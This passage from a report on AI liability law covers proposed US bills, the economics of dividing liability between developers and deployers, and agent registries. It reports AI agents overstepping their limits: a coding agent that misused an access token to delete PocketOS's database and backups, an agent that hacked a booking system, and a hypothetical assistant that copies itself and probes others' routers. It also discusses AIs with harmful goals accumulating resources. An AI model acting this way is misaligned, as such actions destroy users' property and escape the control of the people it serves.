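To deal with the difficulty of proof, Ramakrishnan would bring a "malfunction doctrine" into negligence law. Product liability already has a similar rule. If a new car's brakes fail on an empty road, a jury may infer that the car was defective even if nobody can identify the broken part. Under Ramakrishnan's version, a victim could take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or if it clearly fell short of the safety people can legitimately expect.

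The agent that hacked the Australian booking system would probably meet the first condition, and telling someone that a dangerous boiler is safe might well meet the second. Ramakrishnan writes about developers, but if courts applied the doctrine to deployers too, the neighbour could get her claim against the repair company to a jury by showing what the agent said. The company could reply with its monitoring records, but if it had none, the jury would probably infer that it had been negligent.

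This doctrine would help most where ordinary negligence fails. Monitoring becomes worthwhile for the company once its chance of losing in court reaches one in six, and a jury that expected to see records would probably make the risk at least that high. But a careful company would not have to pay for the remaining $1 of harm, so it would still make some decisions worth less than $8. Juries might also blame careful companies. If they did so half the time, the monitored agent would cost the company $7.50, and the rule would be halfway to strict liability.

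### The CLAIM Act

American lawmakers have begun to turn these ideas into bills. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects that the Trump administration's support for using liability to enforce AI safety will set off conflicts over who pays.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Members of Congress circulate discussion drafts for comment before formally introducing a bill. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm.

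Trahan's stated aim covers ordinary accidents as well as catastrophes. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports. The neighbour upstairs is a third party, the kind of victim Trahan wants to help. But she would be suing the developer, so the repair company would have less reason to replace its clerks only if the developer passed the cost on to the company.

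### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. The bill includes a finding that AI systems shift decision-making power and responsibility away from humans. Its main provisions would treat those systems as products and make their developers liable for defects.

The bill summarized in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would let victims sue a developer for a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express promise about the product, or a product in an unreasonably dangerous or defective condition. Individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could bring claims within four years of when the victim discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Contract terms that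 unreasonably limited this liability would be unenforceable.

Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a developer could be liable for a dangerous defect even if it had taken all possible care. A victim would still have to establish a defect, although this standard resembles strict liability. Bexis (2025), on a product liability blog, criticises the bill for putting strict liability into a single "defective condition" category, which leaves open what counts as a defect in software.

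The repair company's costs could depend on the answer. Suppose its monitored agent gives dangerous advice once in 2,000 decisions. If all dangerous advice counts as a defect, the developer pays for the remaining $1 of harm and may add it to the price. If a court decides that one error in 2,000 is normal for a well-designed agent, nobody pays. American courts might lean towards the second view, since they already treat design defects much like negligence. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* traces that approach to an influential 1998 restatement.

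If a developer broke a relevant safety rule, the bill would treat its product as defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to prevent. Following the rules would only be evidence in the developer's favour. Bexis considers this harsher than the new European directive, under which breaking a safety rule only creates a presumption of a defect.

Deployers get much more protection. The repair company would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, though it could try to recover the money later. Otherwise, if a solvent developer was part of the case, the court would have to dismiss the repair company from it.

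That dismissal could increase the incentive to replace people. The repair company pays for a clerk's carelessness even if the clerk's training was excellent, but it would leave a case about an AI agent's error as soon as a solvent developer joined it. If courts decided that the dismissal also covered ordinary negligence claims, the company could skip monitoring the agent and leave the developer to pay for the errors. The developer could charge careless customers more, but it would first have to find out which customers were careless.

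A firm that builds its own agent would not get this protection, because the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who designs or produces a system for their own commercial use. That would close the gap Ramakrishnan identifies in ordinary product liability for agents that firms build themselves.

The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the victim sued afterwards, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This could compensate earlier victims, but it cannot change decisions developers have already made.

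### A model law for catastrophes

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a model bill for legislatures to adopt. The bill would impose strict liability on companies that develop or control the most powerful general-purpose AI models. It would cover models that are capable of causing catastrophic harm and were trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

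The bill counts harm as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted unexpectedly or on its own. If several developers contributed to the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would remain strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by other people's modified versions.

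The Institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence about a model's design and training. It also says developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. The bill would void such contracts and exempt deployers from the new strict liability, but leave existing negligence and product liability claims in place.

A single poisoning in the flat upstairs is far below the bill's thresholds, so in most cases the bill would not affect whether the repair company kept its clerk. It might have an effect if separate accidents could be counted together, because the thresholds apply to each event or to any 12-month period. If thousands of companies used the same model for safety advice and it contributed to 100 deaths in a year, victims could argue that the developer was strictly liable for all of them. With 99 deaths, they would have to prove negligence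 or a defect. Whether courts could add up unrelated accidents in this way would depend on how a legislature worded the final law.

The table compares the three proposals.

| Proposal | Who is liable | For what harm | Status | Effect on the choice between an employee and an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm that their agents cause to third parties | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Through the price of the agent |
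| AI LEAD Act | Developers; deployers that modify or misuse a system, or when the developer cannot pay | Harm from defective AI systems | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 | Through the price of the agent; protection for deployers could favour replacement |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic harm only | Model text, July 2026 | Probably none, unless courts add up many small accidents |

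Two other proposals would place duties directly on deployers. The Hawley–Murphy bill covers operators as well as developers but, as Graham reports, only for hacking. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would more broadly require developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). That duty could help the neighbour sue the repair company for failing to monitor its agent. But it is still a negligence rule, so a company that monitored properly would not have to pay for the errors that remained.

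## Dividing the bill between the developer and the firm that uses the agent

Most of the American bills would make developers pay when an agent causes harm, so they would affect the repair company's choice between clerks and agents only through the agent's price.

Today, it is often unclear whether the developer or its customer must pay. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as calling it "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

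### How the price carries liability

In the earlier example, the agent costs $6 a decision to run and does $6 of harm, or $1 if the company spends $1 on monitoring. Suppose the developer is liable for all of the harm and knows how each customer uses the agent. It adds $1 a decision to the price for a company that monitors and $6 for one that doesn't. The agent then costs the company $8 with monitoring and $12 without, the same as it costs society, so the company makes the choice it would make if it were liable itself. Splitting the liability equally would change nothing, since a company that monitored would still pay $1 for the harm, 50 cents to victims and 50 cents to the developer.

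The division of liability matters because real prices are much less precise. Suppose the developer can't tell which customers monitor the agent. Three-quarters of its decisions come from customers who do, so the average harm is $2.25, and the developer adds that to the price of every decision. A careful customer pays $9.25 per decision, including monitoring, and a careless one pays $8.25. The careful customer can save $1 by dropping the monitoring. If all careful customers do this, the average harm rises to $6 and the agent's cost to $12. Companies then go back to their clerks, who cost them $9.20, even though a monitored agent would save society $2 per decision.

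A flat subscription doesn't discourage extra use, and it makes light users pay for harm that heavy users cause. Suppose two customers both monitor the agent, and one makes 20,000 decisions a year while the other makes 4,000. Together they cause $24,000 of harm, so the developer adds $12,000 to each subscription. That is 60 cents a decision for the heavy user and $3 for the light one. The light user would pay $10 a decision in total, so it keeps its clerk, while the heavy user pays $7.60.

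An OpenAI services agreement provides for usage-based fees, while Anthropic lets individuals use its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork through subscription plans. Usage-based fees usually depend on how much computing a customer uses, so advice about a dangerous boiler may cost no more than an internal memo.

This could almost eliminate the effect of developer liability on replacement. If one in every 100 tasks is safety advice that does $6 of harm, and the other 99 are harmless, a uniform price rises by only six cents a task. The repair company pays $6.06 for an unmonitored agent that costs society $12, so it replaces its clerks. Customers who use the agent for harmless tasks, such as writing memos, pay most of the developer's liability for the boiler advice. A developer that sold an agent only for boiler advice would have to charge much more, so developer liability should affect replacement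 more when the agent is specialised.

A developer may also absorb some of the cost. *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?* (Langlais and Li, 2024) models a robot manufacturer with no competitors. The manufacturer's price covers its expected maintenance and liability costs per robot, plus a mark-up. If the robot's value to different users is spread evenly, the paper's equations imply that the price rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar of expected liability per robot.

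Partial pass-through doesn't necessarily encourage harmful replacement. Suppose $3.50 of the agent's $6 price is profit. New liability costs the developer $6 a decision, and the developer raises its price by $3, to $9. The company then replaces its $9.20 clerk. This benefits society, because the developer's profit is a transfer and the agent therefore costs society $8.50, compared with $10 for the clerk. A price that covers the developer's costs, including liability, also covers the harm. But if a developer sells at a loss to win customers, its price may leave some of the harm out.

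### The party that can prevent the harm most cheaply

A common principle in the economics of law is to place liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". Langlais and Li cite his 1970 work.

Suppose a fault in the model makes it confuse two types of boiler. The developer can fix the fault for $50,000 and protect all 200 companies that use the agent. Testing for it would cost each company $1,000, or $200,000 in total, so the developer should pay for the errors. The developer also knows more about the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a separate model bill from the one on catastrophes, includes a finding that developers of the most powerful models have practically exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results.

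The firm that uses the agent should usually pay when its own bad instructions cause the harm. If the repair company tells its agent to finish every call within two minutes, and the agent skips the question about the carbon monoxide alarm, the company can fix the problem by changing a sentence. To catch the same mistake, the developer would have to read every customer's instructions and know something about boilers.

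Liability for excessive permissions is harder to assign. The repair company knows that an agent answering questions has no need to delete customer records, so it can easily withhold that power. But if the agent works only with an administrator's password, the company must either grant full access or not use the agent. The developer could offer narrower permissions to all its customers at once.

The deployer is mainly responsible for missing supervision, because it knows which answers can hurt someone and can decide when a person should check them. The developer still has to make supervision practical. A clerk reading a list of actions can't supervise an agent that takes 50 of them a second. Under the Institute's bill, courts deciding whether a model was defective would consider whether people could realistically use its controls, so a stop button that nobody could press in time would not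 be enough.

The principle gives a clear answer when one party can prevent the harm alone. It is less useful when the best result requires both a better model and a careful user, since putting all the liability on one of them removes the other's financial reason to act.

### An expert who relies on an AI system

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this problem mathematically. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option worth nothing and a risky one worth *V*. With probability *q*, the risky option does harm *H*, which is greater than *V*, to someone else, and the expert suffers a loss of *d*, mostly in reputation.

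Before choosing, the expert can buy a recommendation from an AI system. With probability *r* the system is reliable and its recommendation is correct. Otherwise the recommendation is right half the time, so the overall probability that it is right is (1 + *r*)/2. The expert can pay *k* to check the recommendation, which exposes an unreliable one with probability *m*. The developer can invest in raising *r*, but the expert can't see whether it has.

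If the expert is liable, the expert takes all of the harm into account and checks whenever checking is worthwhile. But the developer invests nothing in improving the AI, because the expert can't see an improvement and so won't pay more for it. If the developer is liable when the expert follows the AI's recommendation, the developer invests, but less than would be ideal, and the expert may follow the recommendation carelessly.

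De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4 and *q* = 30%, and with checks that cost 0.2 and catch 80% of unreliable recommendations. Their formulas imply that a liable expert would ignore a system that was less than about 14% reliable, check one between 14% and 89%, and trust a more reliable one without checking. If the developer were liable, the expert would never check.

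On the same figures, including the assumed cost of improving the system, making the expert liable gives the better overall result when the system starts out between about 14% and 65% reliable. Above 65%, the developer should be liable because the developer's investment is worth more than the expert's checks. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the best rule can change as AI improves.

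The table gives the main results for risky activities.

| Who pays | The expert's checking | The developer's investment |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Efficient | None |
| Developer | Often too little, occasionally too much | Some, but less than ideal |
| Developer if the expert checked, otherwise the expert | Too much | Some, but only if the developer expects the expert to check |
| Both, in fixed shares | Better as the expert's share rises | Lower as the expert's share rises |

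When the developer is liable, an expert who cares a lot about their reputation may refuse to use a helpful system because they know they would have too little reason to check it properly. If experts get better at catching errors, the developer may invest less in accuracy because it has fewer accidents to pay for.

The expert in this model can use AI but can't be replaced by it. However, the expert has an extra reason to adopt AI when doing so moves liability to the developer, and that result applies directly to replacement. The model also assumes that both parties can pay in full and that they can't move the liability by contract.

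### A robot that people sometimes control

In Langlais and Li's model, liability depends on who controls a robot. The robot works by itself in suitable conditions, and a person operates it the rest of the time. The manufacturer's research spending determines how often it can work alone. The manufacturer pays for maintenance and may be liable for accidents when the robot works alone, while the operator takes care and may be liable the rest of the time. The model assumes that courts can observe everything and that victims can't protect themselves.

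As in Shavell's model, strict liability and negligence both lead to proper care, but negligence leads to more activity. For a given amount of research, people buy the fewest robots when both parties face strict liability and the most when both face negligence.

Strict liability gives a manufacturer less reason to make a robot that can work alone more often, even if the robot is safer alone. Each such improvement shifts liability for accidents from the user to the manufacturer. Langlais and Li find that the manufacturer does more research and sells more robots if it is liable only for negligence. That isn't always better for society, since a manufacturer can sell too many robots or spend too much on research. They find no combination of rules that is best in every case.

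A developer of AI agents might respond similarly, by requiring a clerk to approve each answer so that liability stays with the deployer. If the clerk has two seconds to read each answer, the requirement changes who pays without making anyone safer.

### How contracts move the bill

A contract between the developer and the repair company can't take away the neighbour's right to sue, because she never agreed to it. But it can determine whether the developer or the repair company bears the cost in the end.

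ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* that limits what each side can owe the other. With some exceptions, it excludes indirect losses, including lost profits and data, and caps liability for other losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For Anthropic's consumer plans, ConductAtlas quotes a cap of six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater.

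OpenAI's business customers can also recover no more than they paid over the past 12 months, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. ConductAtlas separately quotes exceptions to this cap for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses).

Suppose the repair company pays a developer $30,000 a year on terms like these, and a court orders the company to pay $2 million for a poisoning. Even if a fault in the model caused the bad advice, the company could recover at most $30,000, or 1.5% of the damages, unless an exception applied. The cap therefore gives a company that expects to be liable to victims more reason to keep its clerk, and gives the developer less reason to fix the fault. If the company was careful and owes the neighbour nothing, the cap makes no difference, and she can only try to recover from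 the developer.

Developers accept some of their customers' liability. By the end of 2023, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others had promised to protect business customers against certain intellectual property claims, as Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* explains. Anthropic's promise did not cover some claims that arose from a customer's own prompts or from prohibited uses. This division roughly follows the cheapest-preventer principle, since the developer chooses the training data and the customer writes the prompts. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's promise could attract customers and commit Microsoft to preventing infringement, because Microsoft would have to pay for any that occurred. A similar promise covering injuries from bad boiler advice would give the developer a reason to improve that advice.

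### PocketOS: when the deployer is the victim

Terms like these matter most when an agent harms the company using it. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent came from a company called Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent's single command to Railway, which hosted the data, also deleted the backups stored with the database.

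The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it misused an access token with very broad powers, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Railway recovered the data and fixed the part of its system involved, according to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*.

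Four companies might have prevented the deletion. Anthropic could have trained the model to check before destroying data, and Cursor could have made the agent ask for approval. Railway could have required confirmation or stored the backups elsewhere. PocketOS could have kept the token away from the agent and made its own separate backup. Which precaution was easiest depends partly on whether PocketOS could have known what the token allowed. If it could, restricting access might have taken minutes. Otherwise, Railway was better placed to act, and its fix also protects other customers.

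PocketOS had a strong reason to protect its own data, with or without legal liability. De Chiara and colleagues find that a user who bears all of the harm behaves like one who is liable for it. So an assessor should count a firm's own losses as a cost of using the agent, not as unpaid harm. But the AI Incident Database also lists PocketOS's customers and car rental businesses among those harmed. A traveller whose booking vanished might have had no contract with PocketOS, and the loss would probably have been purely financial.

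### Protecting developers when professionals use their tools

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, has proposed shifting more liability to users. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) would protect a developer from civil liability for errors its AI product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client.

To qualify for protection, the developer would have to publish a description of the model's training data, performance and risks, along with the instructions that shape its behaviour. It could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it would have to justify each omission. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and the ways it can fail. If it didn't update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a serious new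 problem, it would lose protection for later harm caused by the delay. The bill would override state law, but it wouldn't protect developers that were reckless or committed fraud.

The bill has not moved past the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. Lummis's office argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals should continue to check AI output and take responsibility for their advice, and that the bill does not create blanket immunity.

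One objection is that professionals would be liable for faults they can't see. Suppose a model misses a certain kind of tumour on scans from one brand of machine. A radiologist who sees a few such scans a year would probably never notice the pattern, but the developer could find it by testing the model on thousands of scans. Yet the bill would protect a developer that carelessly failed to run that test, as long as it met the disclosure rules and wasn't reckless. The bill's definition of an error even includes false output when a reasonable developer could foresee that it would cause harm.

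The objection is only partly right about who would pay. Malpractice usually requires negligence, so a radiologist who reasonably relied on the model might owe nothing, leaving the patient to bear the loss. But the radiologist could still be sued, and a jury might decide that the tumour should have been obvious.

A model by De Chiara and colleagues partly supports the bill's disclosure rules. In the model, if users can see how accurate a system is, making them liable leads to the right amount of checking and the right investment by the developer, because users will pay more for a better system. But a published average accuracy figure might not show how the system performs on one brand of scanner, and the developer can't disclose a fault it hasn't found.

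The bill gives developers a reason not to sell systems that work without a professional, because its protection applies only when a professional uses the tool. But a hospital could still replace nine of its ten radiologists and have the last one approve all the scans. Whether the developer kept its protection might then depend on whether that radiologist was really exercising independent judgement, as the bill's definition of a professional requires. A clerk at the repair company would probably not count as a professional.

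### Joint liability and fixed shares

If both companies contributed to the harm, the law also has to decide how much the neighbour can collect from each. Suppose she loses $100,000, and a court finds the developer 60% responsible and the repair company 40%. If each owes only its own share, and the developer is abroad and ignores the judgment, she gets only the repair company's $40,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $100,000 from the repair company, which can then try to recover $60,000 from the developer.

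Joint liability gives the repair company a reason to choose a supplier that will pay its share. It can also be harsh, because a deployer that was 5% responsible might have to pay everything if it was the only party the victim could reach.

A legislature could instead set the shares in advance, for example at half each. This would avoid arguments about who was more at fault, but it would weaken both companies' reasons to be careful. Suppose the repair company already monitors its agent and could spend another 50 cents a decision to prevent 80 cents of harm. With half the liability, it would save only 40 cents, so it would skip the precaution. The developer could skip worthwhile improvements to the model for the same reason. Basing the shares on each company's conduct partly avoids this problem, because a company that takes less care can expect to pay a larger share.

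Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly liable if a defective model caused harm. The AI LEAD Act would instead dismiss most deployers once a solvent developer joined the case. Under the Institute's bill, courts would divide the cost according to how much each company contributed to the harm and the defect, what it knew about the risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. Like the Institute's catastrophe bill, the product liability bill would void contracts that make other companies cover the developer's liability. It would also bar contract terms that limit claims under it, so a developer probably couldn't use a 12-month cap to avoid paying its share.

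The bill's wording leaves some doubt about how much a victim could collect from one company. The bill makes each company jointly liable "to the extent" that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. A court might read "to the extent" as limiting each company's liability to its own share of the harm, which would defeat the purpose of joint liability. If the model worked properly but the repair company gave it bad instructions, the neighbour would still have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

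## Registering agents so that someone can be held to account

Victims can collect damages only from someone they can find, however the law divides liability between developers and deployers. Unlike a clerk, who has a name and an employer, an AI agent can run anonymously, copy itself and disappear when the job is done. If nobody can trace the agent to its owner, the owner pays no damages, even under strict liability.

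The neighbour upstairs can find out which company gave the boiler advice, because the customer knows. But the rival whose price list the repair company's agent copied may have only requests from rented servers as evidence. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July 2026, when it knew that an AI system had attacked it but didn't know whose system it was. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), internet addresses can help to attribute an incident but may not reliably identify the agent.

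### Finding the owner and telling agents apart

Arbel and colleagues imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out small open-source agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Nobody recognises the agent named in the logs, and the small agents no longer exist. The user, several developers and an outside mapping service could all be responsible.

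The article separates two problems in this story. The first, "thin" identity, is linking an AI's action to a human, such as the user who sent it. The second, "thick" identity, is working out which pieces of software form a single agent with its own stable goals. That agent might be one copy of the assistant, all 17 copies, or a mixture of models from different companies.

Thick identity matters if the law is to penalise the software itself. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't deter Betty. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, a court would have to punish both.

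The case for penalising software is that owners may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and even a careful owner can't watch every step an agent takes. Arbel and colleagues point out that if a shop employee commits murder, the law can punish the employee as well as any manager at fault. They think a penalty that makes an AI agent's goal harder to reach could deter the agent too, whether or not it feels anything. This idea is much more speculative than thin identity. Finding the human or company that has to pay matters more to a victim who wants compensation and to a firm choosing between a clerk and an agent.

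### How a registry would work

Arbel and colleagues describe a registry in some detail. If the repair company used it, the process would go roughly as follows.

1. The company registers as the owner and receives an identification number. The registry also stores a public key, a code that lets anyone check the owner's digital signatures.
2. The company gives its main agent the matching private key, which produces those signatures. The main agent can issue limited permissions, called tokens, to other agents. One might be able to read customer records but not change them, and another might be able to buy parts for up to $100.
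3. When an agent orders a part, it presents its token. The supplier's computer checks the signature against the registry and confirms that the token covers the purchase. An order for $500 would fail, much as a card payment fails above the cardholder's limit.
4. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the token back to the main key, and from there to the company.

Web browsers already use similar technology to check that a website is genuine, and Arbel and colleagues expect each check to take a fraction of a second.

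Getting people to use a registry is harder. A supplier that sells on credit has a good reason to ask who owns an agent, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to ask beforehand. Some businesses also prefer not to know, because checking costs money and might lose them customers. Arbel and colleagues would therefore make registration compulsory for agents that take economically significant actions, and require businesses to check for it. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. Banks and payment companies would turn unregistered agents away, and presenting a false credential could be a crime.

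The signatures would show who authorised an action, but not whether it was careless. To prove negligence, the neighbour would still need the agent's conversation with the customer, the company's test results and its monitoring records. A registry doesn't automatically give her any of these.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill on consumer agents from Senator Warner's office, would require agents to record their actions as they happen and give the records to their user on request. Anyone else the agent injures would have no such right, and the user could tell the agent to delete the records. The injured person would probably have to sue and ask a court to order disclosure. American courts can penalise people who destroy evidence when they expect a lawsuit, but a company that deletes its logs every week may have nothing left by the time anyone complains. A registration law could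 prevent this by requiring companies to keep the logs for as long as victims can sue.

### Identifiers for agents

Researchers proposed identifiers for AI agents before most of the recent incidents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested linking each action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. Later that year, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed giving an ID to each *instance* of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information about it, and an investigator could use the ID as a starting point. Chan and colleagues thought IDs were most warranted for systems that could have a large impact, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people.

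Chan and colleagues expected demand from important users of IDs to encourage adoption. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes, however, that a service that deals only with agents can insist on an ID, but one that also deals with other visitors may find this harder. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, published that November, said it was too early to tell whether identity schemes would be effective or practical at scale. It listed cost, integration with existing systems and tampering among the problems to solve.

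### Registration as a condition of doing business

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes making registration a condition of any significant economic activity by an agent. The paper compares this with the rules for companies, cars and ships, which must register before they can trade, use public roads or sail abroad. Registering a car makes its owner easier to find after a crash, although it doesn't prevent crashes.

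The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), proposed in a paper published in November 2026, would link each agent to an identified person or company and to a machine-readable statement of what the agent is allowed to do. Software would check the agent's actions against that statement and could block them or refer them to a human.

Blycha and colleagues want to fix two problems with liability. The first is "orphan" agents, whose deployers have died, dissolved, hidden their identity or never existed as legal persons. Orphans couldn't register, so businesses that followed the rules wouldn't deal with them. The second is deployers that admit owning an agent but deny responsibility for something they didn't direct or foresee. A record of the agent's permissions would make that denial less convincing.

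This second argument is fairly strong in a dispute between the repair company and its parts supplier, because both can check what the agent had permission to buy. It is weaker when applied to the neighbour. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a company can't decide what was reasonably foreseeable by writing its own instructions, and they don't examine how the record would affect liability to outsiders or strict liability. A company called Nooriam also has a commercial interest in the system, because it develops the underlying protocols, and governments that adopted them would currently depend on it for testing and certification.

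Blycha and colleagues also describe a proposal by Kevin Werbach with three levels of registration. The first gives the agent an identifier. The second records its function and responsible deployer, in return for some legal protection. The third requires the deployer to post a bond. The legal protection encourages deployers to register voluntarily, but if it reduces what they owe to victims, it also encourages them to replace employees with agents.

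The European Union's AI Act requires providers to register high-risk AI systems in a database before selling them or putting them into service. Blycha and colleagues think this requirement probably doesn't cover most AI agents.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, and it is before the Senate Commerce Committee. *AI AGENT Act*, his office's summary of the bill, describes a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) registry of trusted agents. Under the June draft, the agents' providers would register, rather than the agents themselves.

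The bill is mainly about competition. It would let people use an agent of their choice on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers, so a large shopping site couldn't admit only its own agent. Providers would have to register before their agents could use the platforms' interfaces. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they met the rules, and it or an approved certification body would evaluate each registration within 180 days. It is unclear from the draft whether agents could operate before that evaluation was finished.

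Agents would owe their users duties of care and loyalty, and the FTC could fine or deregister providers that broke the rules. But Davis Wright Tremaine, an American law firm, points out that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake or acts without authority. The duties would also protect only the agent's users. The bill would not cover the repair company's agent if it only answered customers' questions about boilers.

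Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write security standards for organisations that use agents. The standards would cover tamper-proof logs and a continuously updated inventory of every agent. They would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. Several companies and trade groups support the bill, but Sabin notes that other AI bills have made little progress in this Congress.

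The Gottheimer–Lawler bill is about security, but it could help some victims. Courts can treat a widely accepted safety standard, even a voluntary one, as evidence of what reasonable care requires. If most companies kept tamper-proof logs, the repair company would find it harder to explain why it didn't.

The table compares the four main proposals.

| Proposal | Who or what it identifies | Scope | Status | Meant for liability? |
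|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDs from Chan and colleagues | Each instance of an AI system | AI systems generally, especially those with a large impact | Research proposal, 2024 | Partly; IDs help investigators find out whom to pursue |
| AULA | The agent, the person responsible for it and its permissions | All significant economic activity by agents | Research proposal, November 2026 | Yes, but its effect on liability to outsiders is unexamined |
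| AI AGENT Act | The agent's provider | Consumer agents on very large platforms | In a Senate committee | No |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The agents an organisation uses | Voluntary for most organisations | Announced in the House, September 2026 | No, though its standards could help to prove carelessness |

### Corporations run by AI

Arbel and colleagues want registration to create a new kind of legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AIs would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The idea has some precedent, since Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions partly through software.

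An A-corp would be responsible for every action taken with its credential. It couldn't avoid liability by arguing that an agent had acted outside its job, as an employer sometimes can with an employee. If an agent with a valid credential defrauded a stranger while buying party supplies, the stranger could sue the A-corp.

Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to solve the problem of thick identity without anyone having to inspect the software. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and it would hold them through the A-corp. If the A-corp had to pay damages, the AIs running it would have fewer resources, so they would have a reason to prevent harm. They would also have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. A-corps whose AIs chose badly would run out of money and close.

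The argument depends on the A-corp having enough to lose. Arbel and colleagues accept that an owner who disliked how the AIs were spending the money could withdraw it and close the A-corp. They also cite the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who argues for banning algorithms from running businesses because the arrangement would be useful mostly for crime. They reply that A-corps would have known owners, and that governments could require A-corps to register to get access to important markets and computing power.

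Another worry is that A-corps would help AIs with harmful goals build up wealth and power. Arbel and colleagues respond that such AIs would seek resources anyway, and that the state can monitor, tax and confiscate property more easily when a registered entity holds it. The second claim is plausible for property an A-corp declares, but AIs might keep some of their resources elsewhere.

### Whether limited liability creates a new shield

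Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for A-corps. The owners could lose what they had invested, but victims ordinarily couldn't pursue their other assets.

Suppose the repair company moves its boiler advice into an A-corp that holds $20,000, and that its unmonitored agent causes three poisonings in every million decisions, each doing $2 million of harm, and no other harm. Even under strict liability, the A-corp can pay only $20,000 for a poisoning. If the company starts a new A-corp after each one, these payments add six cents a decision to the agent's $6 running cost, for a total of $6.06, compared with at least $8 for the clerk.

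The company would also have no reason to pay $1 a decision for monitoring, because preventing five-sixths of the harm would save the A-corp only five cents a decision. Without monitoring, the cost to society rises from $8 a decision to $12, even though the owner's name is on the register.

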